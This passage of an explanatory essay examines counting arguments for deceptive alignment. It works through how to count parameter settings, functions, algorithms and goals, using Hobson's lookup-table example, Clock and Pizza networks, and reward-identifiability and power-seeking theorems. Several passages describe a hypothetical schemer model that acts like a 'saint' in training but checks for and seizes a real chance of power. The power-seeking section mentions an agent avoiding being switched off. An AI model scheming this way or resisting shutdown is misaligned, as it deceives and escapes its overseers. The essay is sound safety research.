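Belrose and Pope could not compute what share of these functions also get more than half of the test problems right, because the number was too small for their software. One can bound the share by hand for all N = 99,999,008 remaining problems. To get at least half of them right, a function must get every problem right in some set of N/2 problems. There are fewer than 2^N such sets, and a randomly chosen function gets all of a given set right with probability 19,999^(−N/2). Multiplying these two numbers shows that fewer than one function in 10^184,900,000 succeeds. Yet the trained networks generalised to new problems.

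Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when developers adjust the initial weights and step size to suit the width. This conflicts with another prediction of the parody, that larger networks should do worse because they can compute more of the bad functions.

The count of functions fails partly because no parameter setting computes most of these functions. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 settings, or about 10^4,816,480, so it can compute at most that many of the 10^430,096,561 functions. It would need roughly 89 million such parameters just to have as many settings as there are functions.

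This can't be the whole explanation, because networks can also compute plenty of functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to answer the training examples correctly and a separate set of examples wrongly. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Many were close in parameter space to networks that ordinary training finds. In one classification task, they scored below 53% on test data, while the ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%.

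Bad settings therefore exist, and some are nearby, but their existence doesn't show how much volume they occupy. The experiments on seven inputs make it plausible that addition has an unusually large preimage, since it is a simple function by almost any measure. But the addition experiment didn't measure preimages, and training might favour good functions for other reasons too. The result rules out the assumption that training picks uniformly among the functions that fit, but it is compatible with training picking roughly uniformly among the settings that fit.

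### Unused space

Evan Hubinger responded to the parody with an argument that contains a deliberate mistake for readers to find. A learner receives finitely many points on a straight line and weighs all possible programs by a universal prior, which gives longer programs less weight. Someone then argues that there is only one way to implement the line, whereas a program that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere. They conclude that memorising must have more total weight, so the learner will memorise.

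Hubinger accepts the last step, that more total weight means more likely. He thinks the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to implement the line. Many different programs draw the same line, and adding comments or other code that does nothing to the shortest one produces more of them. The total weight should include all of these programs.

Hubinger said that the counting arguments he favours for deceptive alignment had always been about parameterisations, and he agreed that counting functions doesn't work. A critic found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's phrase "only one saint", since symmetries alone give any model a great many parameter settings. The critic added that Hubinger himself had said nobody knows enough about parameterisations to count them. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk, and that he usually reasons from a simplified prior over programs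 or circuits. His arguments therefore depend on how well such a prior represents real networks.

Donald Hobson illustrated the same idea with numbers. Suppose a network is equivalent to a computer program in a one-megabyte file, or 8,000,000 bits. A lookup table of the training data takes half the file and leaves 4,000,000 bits free. A short program that computes the answers takes one kilobyte and leaves 7,992,000 bits free. The free bits can hold anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 files with the lookup table and 2^7,992,000 with the short program.

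The reversal happens if, for example, every change to the free bits next to the lookup table changes some answer outside the training data, while the free bits next to the short program are comments that have no effect on its answers.

| | Lookup table | Short program |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 2^4,000,000 | 1 |
| Files per function | 1 | 2^7,992,000 |
| Files in total | 2^4,000,000 | 2^7,992,000 |

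Lookup tables lead by 2^4,000,000 to 1 among functions, but the short program leads by 2^3,992,000 to 1 (about 10^1,201,700 to 1) among files. The free bits can take any values without changing the output, like the incoming weight and bias of the spare unit in the two-unit network.

Hobson cautioned that the spare data only has to go unused during training and could affect the output on other inputs. A program could check whether an input comes from training, give the sensible answer if it does, and otherwise run whatever nonsense the spare data contains. Such a program fits the training data as well as one that never runs the spare data, and the only extra space it needs is for the check. If the check takes 100 bytes, or 800 bits, these files are rarer by a factor of 2^800 than files that never run their spare data, but they still vastly outnumber the lookup tables. With a one-bit check,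 they would be rarer only by a factor of two.

The honest program's lead then depends on how hard it is to tell training inputs from other inputs. In the addition experiment, this would be hard if the training problems were chosen at random. Specifying exactly which 992 of the 100,000,000 problems were used takes about 18,000 bits, so the honest program would lead by a factor of about 2^18,000. If all the training problems involved numbers below 5,000, a very short check would be enough to identify them, and counting files would give little reason to expect correct answers above 5,000. Hobson's figures also depend on there being only one sensible program that fits the training data. A schemer needs a similar check to recognise a real opportunity for power, but the example doesn't show how long that check would be.

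### When outputs are real numbers

The experiments with Boolean functions work because two networks either agree on all 128 outputs or they don't. Most networks output real numbers, so two functions whose outputs differ by a trillionth on one input count as different. In a tanh network with one hidden layer of n units, almost every parameter setting computes a function that only 2^n × n! settings compute. These settings have zero volume, as in the one-weight network, so P(f) is zero for each of these functions.

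We therefore need a coarser idea of sameness, such as one based on a threshold. The seven-input networks also produce a real number internally, which the researchers convert to 0 or 1 depending on which side of a cut-off it falls. Likewise, the coin-collecting model could make the move with the highest score, and we could treat two models as the same if they always make the same move. This ignores how strongly a model prefers a move. A model that prefers "left" by 51% to 49% counts as the same as one that prefers it by 99% to 1%, although they would behave very differently if they chose moves at random in those proportions, as language models often do with words. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues listed problems with continuous outputs as future work.

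Another option is to use a tolerance c, as Scherlis and Belrose do. Here c is the largest difference allowed between two functions' outputs. The two-unit network shows how this favours simple functions. To stay within c of a function that needs both units, all seven parameters must be accurate to roughly c, so the volume of acceptable settings shrinks like c^7. To stay within c of 3 tanh(x + 1), it is enough for four parameters to be accurate to roughly c and for the spare unit's outgoing weight to be within roughly c of zero. The spare unit's incoming weight and bias remain free, so the volume shrinks only like c^5, up to slowly changing factors. The ratio of the simpler function's volume to the other's therefore grows roughly like 1/c², so reducing c from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it about 100 times larger.

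A tolerance also does not sort functions into separate groups. Suppose c is 1 and three networks always output 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The network that outputs 0.8 counts as the same as each of the other two, but those two count as different. The preimages therefore overlap, and the odds rule no longer applies directly. Rounding every output to the nearest whole number would restore separate groups, but it would put nearly equal outputs, such as 0.49 and 0.51, in different groups.

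Nor do the settings within a tolerance have to be near each other. Consider these two functions:

1,000 tanh(x + 0.001) − 1,000 tanh(x)

2,000 tanh(x + 0.0005) − 2,000 tanh(x)

The two settings give outputs that never differ by more than about 0.0002, but their outgoing weights differ by 1,000, and swapping units or changing signs doesn't bring them closer. They count as one function at a tolerance of 0.001 and as two at 0.0001. Bioli and colleagues prove that if a sequence of functions approaches a fixed function that needs all the hidden units, the weights along the sequence can't grow without limit. This result doesn't give a distance for any particular tolerance, so a search near one known setting could miss a large part of the volume.

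The choice of inputs also matters. A tolerance on the largest difference treats two models as different if they disagree strongly on even one input, while a tolerance on the average difference can treat them as the same. Suppose two models, a saint and a schemer, behave identically except on one input in a billion, where the schemer has a real chance to seize power. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average difference is at most one in a billion, so under a tolerance of one in a million on that average, the two models count as the same function.

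## From functions to algorithms

Two networks that compute the same function may reach its outputs by different steps. This matters for scheming because a schemer behaves like a saint in training but for a different reason, which is a reason to count algorithms instead of functions. However, people use the word "algorithm" in two senses, one finer-grained than a function and the other coarser.

In one usage, an algorithm is a fully specified procedure. It computes exactly one function, but many algorithms may compute the same function, so the levels from finest to coarsest are parameter settings, algorithms and functions. In the other usage, an algorithm is a type of procedure with a slot to fill, such as "look the answer up in a table" or "predict the result of each move and pick the one that scores best". A different table or scoring rule can give a different function, so one algorithm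 covers many functions, and algorithms are the coarser level. The four-level example in "How a count changes under a many-to-one map" followed this second order.

### One small game counted both ways

Suppose a screen shows two different objects, one on the left and one on the right, and each is a coin, a staple or a paperclip. There are six possible screens. The agent responds to each screen by moving left or right, so there are 2^6 = 64 functions from screens to moves.

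One type of procedure, a table, stores one move for each screen, and there is one table for each of the 64 functions. Another type, a search, stores a ranking of the three objects and moves towards whichever object on the screen ranks higher. There are six rankings, and each gives a different function.

| What counts as one algorithm | Tables | Searches | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular procedure | 64 | 6 | 8.6% |
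| A type of procedure | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If algorithms are particular procedures, there are 70 of them for 64 functions. The six functions that follow a ranking have two procedures each (a table and a search), and the other 58 have only a table. Functions that follow a ranking are therefore 9.4% of the functions but account for 17.1% of the procedures.

If we count types of algorithm, there are only two, table lookup and search. The gap between this count and the number of particular procedures widens quickly as the game grows. With ten kinds of object, there are 90 screens, about 1.2 × 10^27 tables and about 3.6 million rankings, each of which gives one search. Searches make up about 3 in 10^21 of the particular procedures, but half of the types.

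The types also overlap, because a table and a search can compute the same function. If all 64 functions in the small game are equally probable, the probability that the agent searches could range from 0 to 9.4%, depending on how often agents with one of the six ranking functions compute it by searching.

### When two procedures are the same algorithm

To count procedures, we have to decide which differences between them matter. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, groups programs into algorithms. For example, mergesort and quicksort both sort a list, and two programmers may write different programs for each. Those four programs implement two algorithms, which compute one function. Each program belongs to one algorithm and each algorithm computes one function, so the maps from programs to algorithms and from algorithms to functions are both many-to-one.

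Yanofsky puts two programs in the same group if they are "essentially" the same. For example, they might carry out two unrelated steps in opposite orders, or one might do in a single loop what the other does in two. He takes a position between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. He grants that which programs to group together is a subjective choice and may depend on one's purpose. A sequel, *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), works out how each choice of grouping rules gives the set of algorithms a different structure.

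We can treat a network's parameter setting as a program in this sense. In the two-unit network from "From parameters to functions", eight settings compute 3 tanh(x + 1) + 2 tanh(2x − 1). If we count each setting as a separate algorithm, the function has eight algorithms. If we ignore the order of the units, it has four. If we also ignore sign reversals within a unit, it has one.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no set of rules captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Take 48 and 18:

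- Division keeps the remainder each time. 48 divided by 18 leaves 12, 18 divided by 12 leaves 6, and 12 divided by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6.
- Subtraction takes the smaller number from the larger until they are equal. The pairs are (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6).
- A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. 48 is 6 away from 54, which is a multiple of 18, and 18 is itself a multiple of 6, so the answer comes after two steps.

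Euclid described his algorithm using repeated subtraction, but textbooks usually present it with division. People also speak of the Euclidean algorithm for polynomials, which computes a different function, so there they use "algorithm" to mean a type of procedure. Blass and colleagues similarly ask whether quicksort is one algorithm or a separate one for each way of ordering the items.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on our purpose. Suppose one program computes g, another computes f, and we want f(g(x)). We could store all of g(x) and run the second program on it, or we could recompute each character of g(x) whenever the second program needs it. The first method is faster, and the second uses less memory. On a device with very little memory, these are two different algorithms, but elsewhere the difference may be an implementation detail.

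Of their examples, chains of small changes make algorithms hardest to count. One of the three writers sorts exam papers by dividing the stack into small piles, putting each pile in order by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the piles in pairs. This is mergesort if each pile starts with one paper, and insertion sort, a quite different method, if there is only one pile. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough of these changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. If every neighbouring pair in the chain counts as the same algorithm, and sameness carries over from pair to pair, the whole chain is one algorithm. Otherwise we have to cut it at some arbitrary pile size. The same problem arises if we treat networks as the same when their outputs match within a tolerance.

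The later paper *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) assumes only that there is a family of sameness relations, rather than a single one, and that each captures the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm" to some degree. We can still count algorithms if we state which relation we are using, but the number then depends on that relation as well as on the networks.

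### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but they used 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle and then used one of two methods to add them.

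The first method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each number as the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle, so adding two angles requires multiplying these positions.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network has to treat the two ends of the line alike, which requires an absolute value instead of a multiplication. Two ReLU units can easily compute an absolute value, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)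 = |z|.

The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 10 and 4 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

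Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input affect how strongly another counts. Clock networks use it to multiply. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that ranged from ordinary attention to fixed attention, which ignores the inputs. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock and those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention setting. Giving each algorithm a probability of 1/2 because there are two would be wrong on both sides of the change.

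The networks also used more than two methods. Some seemed to run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about 34% of the trained one-layer networks had circular arrangements, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the other networks for later, so the number of methods they explained is a poor guide to how many exist, even for a task this simple.

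It is also debatable whether Clock and Pizza networks compute the same function. They give the same answers but score the possible answers differently. For numbers a and b and a possible answer c, the scores from one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers in the simplest arrangement. On the 12-hour clock, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7. The Pizza gives it about 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 6 + 7. If functions are about final answers, this is one function with two algorithms. If they are about scores, it is two functions, and the example no longer shows that one function can have several algorithms.

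Later work has lowered the count. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) restates the difference between the Clock and the Pizza as a difference in what happens after attention, where one adds angles and the other adds positions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both at a coarser level, where they are one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, groups of units respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together narrow down the answer.

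### How many algorithms one network has

So far each network has had one procedure, even if people disagree about how to group the procedures. Research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithm from its internal activity, also casts doubt on whether each network has only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check nearly every explanation of how it worked.

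They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Then they looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a network follows a formula, researchers run the network on one input, overwrite some of its internal activity with activity from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. They tried two candidate formulas by hand. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's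 units.

These totals overstate the number of algorithms, because the same formula in two places counts as two explanations. But both formulas passed, so the formula itself is ambiguous, as well as its location. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

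If a network can have several algorithms, there is no map from parameter settings to algorithms, and the preimages of different algorithms overlap. To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers need a rule that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's intermediate values. Most use linear rules, which only take weighted sums of unit activities. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible rule is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task.

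The proof has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions explain much of this result. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough rule can extract any intermediate value that an algorithm would have computed from that input. If each output can be produced by some state of the layer, the rule can also turn an overwritten value into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

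In practice, such rules fitted networks that couldn't do the task. One test used sentences like "Ann and Bob were at the shop. Bob gave a pen to", where the next word should be "Ann". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose intermediate value records the order of the names. With a flexible rule, it perfectly matched language models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well.

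Searching for an algorithm may still be worthwhile. The theorem only shows that a rule exists, and finding it may require a form of extreme overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested the rules on names that weren't used to fit them, the match was poor. Linear rules came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's progress at the task more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear rules in this case, but they could not justify that preference formally.

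For counting, the theorem means that without a limit on the rules, the algorithm level adds no information beyond the function level. Suppose a function has ten algorithms that meet the conditions. Every network that computes the function then matches all ten, so all ten have the same preimage, and adding up the preimage volumes counts each network ten times.

### What a fixed standard restores

We could try to fix this by choosing in advance which parts of a network to consider, which translation rules to allow and which tests an algorithm has to pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some choice like this is unavoidable. Any circuit is a perfectly accurate description of itself, and changing the level of detail gives other accurate descriptions, so "the same interpretation" has a useful meaning only relative to a level of detail.

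But a fixed standard doesn't guarantee one algorithm per network. Méloux and colleagues used a fixed standard and still found thousands of explanations, and choosing the simplest did not single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a small example. Two units, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone gives the right output, so two circuits tie for smallest.

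Stricter tests can decide between these circuits. If we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B outputs 0. If we force A to 0 when the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but a circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units passes, and that circuit is the whole network. If we applied tests like these to every unit of a large network, they might leave only descriptions nearly as detailed as the network itself. Counting those descriptions would be close to counting parameter settings.

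The other option is to merge explanations that are functionally interchangeable. Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether this is possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable, so they could be merged into one algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results can be right, because changing the inputs may produce interchangeable circuits even if changing the method of analysis does not.

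The ambiguity may also depend on the question a model is answering. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of units that seemed to explain a model's answers and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

The level of detail also has a large effect on the count. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are similar across inputs for the same task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single units differ between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task. Counting algorithms by their large components would therefore tend to give too few, and counting them by single units would tend to give too many.

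When several algorithms fit a network, we can still get a proper map by labeling each network with the complete set of algorithms that pass the tests. Suppose that of 100 networks that compute XOR, 20 fit only the first formula, 30 fit only the second and 50 fit both. Counting by formula includes the last 50 twice, but counting by set puts each network in only one of three groups, so the odds rule works again. However, we can't tell from the label "both" which formula those 50 networks follow, or whether that question has an answer. Belrose denies that networks have determinate algorithms, while Hubinger prefers to count algorithms. "What each level of counting implies about schemers" discusses this dispute.

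The choice of standard directly affects a count of schemers. If an algorithm is a type of procedure, a saint and a schemer may share one, in which case the count can't separate them. A finer standard could separate them because only the schemer checks for a real chance of power. But if the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem hold on the training inputs, an unrestricted translation rule would match the schemer's procedure, including this check, to the saint's network. To rule this out, researchers would have to limit the translation rules, and choosing the right limit would require evidence about how networks store information.

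## From algorithms to goals

The premises of the counting argument are about goals. To count goals, we need to decide when two descriptions refer to the same goal and which goals fit a given network. Both questions have several reasonable answers, and the count depends on which ones we pick.

### When two reward functions are the same goal

Theorists usually study goals in a simplified world, a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of several states. The agent picks an action, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, so it corresponds to a network's function. The agent's return is

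G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the first step and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

An agent starts in the first room of a three-room corridor and can walk back and forth between the first two rooms. The third room contains a coin, and the game ends there. Reaching the coin earns 10, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight to the coin has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning back once on the way has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

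Doubling every reward doubles both returns, so the agent's choices stay the same. The same is true of any positive multiple.

Adding a constant k to the reward at every step is harmless if the game never ends, because every return rises by the same amount, k/(1 − γ). But the corridor game can end. If we add 2 to the reward at each step, walking straight to the coin has a return of 12.8, while pacing between the first two rooms forever has a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the agent would never fetch the coin.

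Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a third kind of change, potential shaping, always preserves the optimal policies. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states where the game ends, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potentials of the three rooms be 4, 5 and 0. Stepping forward from the first room now earns 0.5, stepping back earns −1.4, and reaching the coin earns 5. Walking straight to the coin has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and turning back once has a return of 3.29. Both returns are 4 lower than before, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the subtraction of the starting room's potential remains. An agent with this reward function seems to care about progress as well as coins, but its best choices are the same. There are infinitely many ways to choose the potentials.

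Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes make no difference for many different purposes. One of these changes, redistribution, applies when an action has a random result. It alters the rewards for the possible results but keeps their average the same. Their findings include these four:

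| What we hold fixed | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| A policy with a known kind of random error | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | Positive rescaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps |
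| The exact return of every possible history | Shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps |

Random errors can reveal more about a reward function than perfect choices. An agent that always picks the better of two options makes the same choice whether the gap in value is 1 or 10. In the standard model of random error, the agent picks the better option about 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time if it is 10. Rescaling the reward changes these percentages, so reward functions that differ only in scale can count as different goals for an error-prone agent even though they are the same goal for a perfect one.

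### Many goals for one policy, many policies for one goal

A single reward function can have many optimal policies. If the corridor had ten forks, each with two branches of equal length, 2^10 = 1,024 policies would be optimal for the coin reward. Several procedures, such as a table lookup or a search, could also produce each policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward function behind observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a programmer would otherwise have to list every behaviour that matters, from stopping at red lights to staying off the pavement, and decide how much each matters. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the method, describes the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is never empty, because every policy is optimal if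 all rewards are 0.

A fixed rule for turning rewards into policies assigns exactly one policy to each reward function. Goals are then the finer level and policies the coarser one. This reverses the order in the earlier four-level example, where one goal covered many functions. Without such a rule, the relation is many-to-many, and we need the conditional probabilities introduced in "How a count changes under a many-to-one map" to count.

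Even with a rule, some solutions are trivial. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) shows that the logarithm of an agent's policy is one reward function that fits its behaviour, and that all the others follow from it by a transformation. For example, if an agent picks B 73% of the time and C 27% of the time, we can give B a reward of ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 and C a reward of ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31. The standard model of random error then predicts exactly these percentages. These rewards only restate how often the agent picks each option, so we can't learn from them why it prefers B.

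More data can narrow the set if it comes from different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that for agents with this kind of randomness, observing behavior under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. This is because the formula for potential shaping contains γ, so a shaping term that doesn't change behavior at γ = 0.9 generally does at γ = 0.5.

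Data from one environment may be of little use in predicting what an agent will value in another. For example, a box might contain a coin or a staple with equal probability in training. One agent values the coin at 10 and the staple at 0, while another values the coin at −990 and the staple at 1,000. Opening the box is worth 5 on average to both, so they may behave identically throughout training. If every box after training contains a staple, opening one is worth 0 to the first agent and 1,000 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the results of actions have changed, a reward function that fits the old environment can give those actions any average value in the new one. The theorem doesn't apply if rewards depend only on the state and the action, because reward then can't be shifted between an action's possible results.

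A saint's goal and a schemer's could diverge in a similar way. The theorem shows that such pairs of goals can exist, but it doesn't give the probability of either.

### Separating a goal from the skill that serves it

So far we have assumed that we know how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes any biases and mistakes the agent has. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

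Any reward function then fits any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Three other pairs that fit the coin-collecting agent are also strange:

- The planner only looks one step ahead, and the reward function gives 1 for doing what the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the worst immediate action, and the reward function gives −1 for what the agent does and 0 for anything else.
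- The planner is an ordinary one run in reverse, and the agent hates coins but is so bad at avoiding them that it collects every one.

Observing the agent in more environments may not help, because these pairs can fit its behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the coin-lover to the coin-hater. Armstrong and Mindermann compare pairs by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length, and the coin-hater is only a few bits longer because it just needs two minus signs. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy has 1,000,000 bits, and that simple conversions, such as applying a planner to a reward function, add at most 100 bits. One such conversion turns any pair that fits the policy into the policy itself, so no such pair can be shorter than 999,900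 bits. The pair whose planner ignores its input can be built from the policy with a similar conversion, so it has at most about 1,000,100 bits and is among the simplest explanations.

They also argue that, for humans, any sensible pair is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible pair has to include that difference. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

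Simplicity can still favor some pairs over others despite this result, because two pairs of "comparable" length can get very different weights. If each extra bit halves a pair's weight, as in the universal prior, then a coin-hater that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the coin-lover's weight. The conjecture may also fail for a machine that contains a short search procedure and a compact goal, because the sensible pair could be as short as any other. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character.

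People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Such assumptions would easily rule out the coin-hater. Ruling out the schemer is harder, because a schemer is a competent planner with an intelligible aim, and its behaviour in training is as consistent with being a schemer as with being a saint.

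### Left or right

A small game shows how counts of goals, policies and outcomes can differ. An agent starts at a fork. Going left ends the game at A, and going right leads to a room where the agent chooses between B and C.

A goal here is a strict ranking of the three outcomes. A complete policy specifies a move at the fork and a choice in the room, even if the agent never gets there. An agent that picks its best available option at each point turns the six rankings into policies as follows:

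| Rankings, best outcome first | Policy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Left, and B in the room |
| A, C, B | Left, and C in the room |
| B, A, C and B, C, A | Right, then B |
| C, A, B and C, B, A | Right, then C |

Going right is best under four of the six rankings and leads to two of the three outcomes, but only two of the four complete policies go right. The odds rule accounts for the difference, since each policy that goes right is best for two rankings and each policy that goes left is best for one.

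The table assumes that the agent would choose well in a room it never enters. Without that assumption, an agent that ranks A first could have either left-hand policy, because its choice between B and C doesn't affect what happens. There are then eight matching pairs of a ranking and a policy, and the agent goes right in four of them, or 50%, but this counts each ranking with A first twice.

The gap grows with the number of outcomes. If the room had 99 outcomes instead of two, 99% of rankings would favour going right, but still only half of the complete policies would go right.

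Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove a general theorem about counts like the four in six. They start with any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way to rearrange those rewards. If one action leads to options that include a copy of everything another action offers, plus more, then at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. In the small game, B alone is a copy of A, and C is extra. They define power, roughly, as the average value an agent could obtain across many possible goals. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the room is worth 2/3 on average, because the agent can take the better of B and C, while A is worth 1/2. Researchers became interested in the result because A could stand for the agent being switched off.

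The count depends on how we weigh reward functions. If we draw all three values from the same range, 0 to 1, going right is best two-thirds of the time. If we draw A's value from 0 to 2 instead, it is above 1 half the time, and A is then certain to be best. A is also best in a third of the remaining cases, so going right is best only one-third of the time. The theorem counts rearrangements of the same rewards, so it doesn't rule out a lopsided distribution like this one.

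The probability also depends on how much the agent discounts the future. If B and C arrive one step later than A, the agent compares A with γ times the better of the two. With all three values drawn from 0 to 1, going right is best with probability 2γ/3, which is close to two-thirds if γ is almost 1, half if γ is 0.75 and one-third if γ is 0.5. The part of the theorem about final outcomes therefore applies to agents that discount the future very little.

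Turner himself later called the paper an irrelevant counting argument, at least for predicting what training produces. The theorem concerns an agent that is optimal for a reward function drawn from a distribution. In training, developers choose the reward and use it to update the network, which doesn't guarantee that the network will optimally pursue that reward function or any other. If developers reward the agent for reaching A in the small game, training may well produce an agent that goes left, even though four of the six rankings favour going right. The theorem remains useful for the narrower question of what a competent agent would do if its goal came from a distribution that is symmetric across the outcomes.

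### How finely to divide goals

The count of six goals depends on treating each ranking as a separate goal. If rankings with the same optimal policies count as the same goal, ignoring choices in unvisited rooms, there are only three goals, one for each favourite outcome. If strength of preference matters, there are infinitely many, because an agent that slightly prefers B to A accepts different gambles from one that strongly prefers B.

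Outside toy games, there are even more ways to count goals. "Wants paperclips" could be one goal or millions. It can be divided by whether a bent paperclip counts, or a plastic one, or one in another galaxy, and by whether one paperclip today is worth two next year. Twenty yes-or-no distinctions like these divide the goal into 2^20, or 1,048,576, finer goals. "Wants gold coins" can be divided in the same way, so a count of one saint and many schemers depends on dividing only the schemers' goals.

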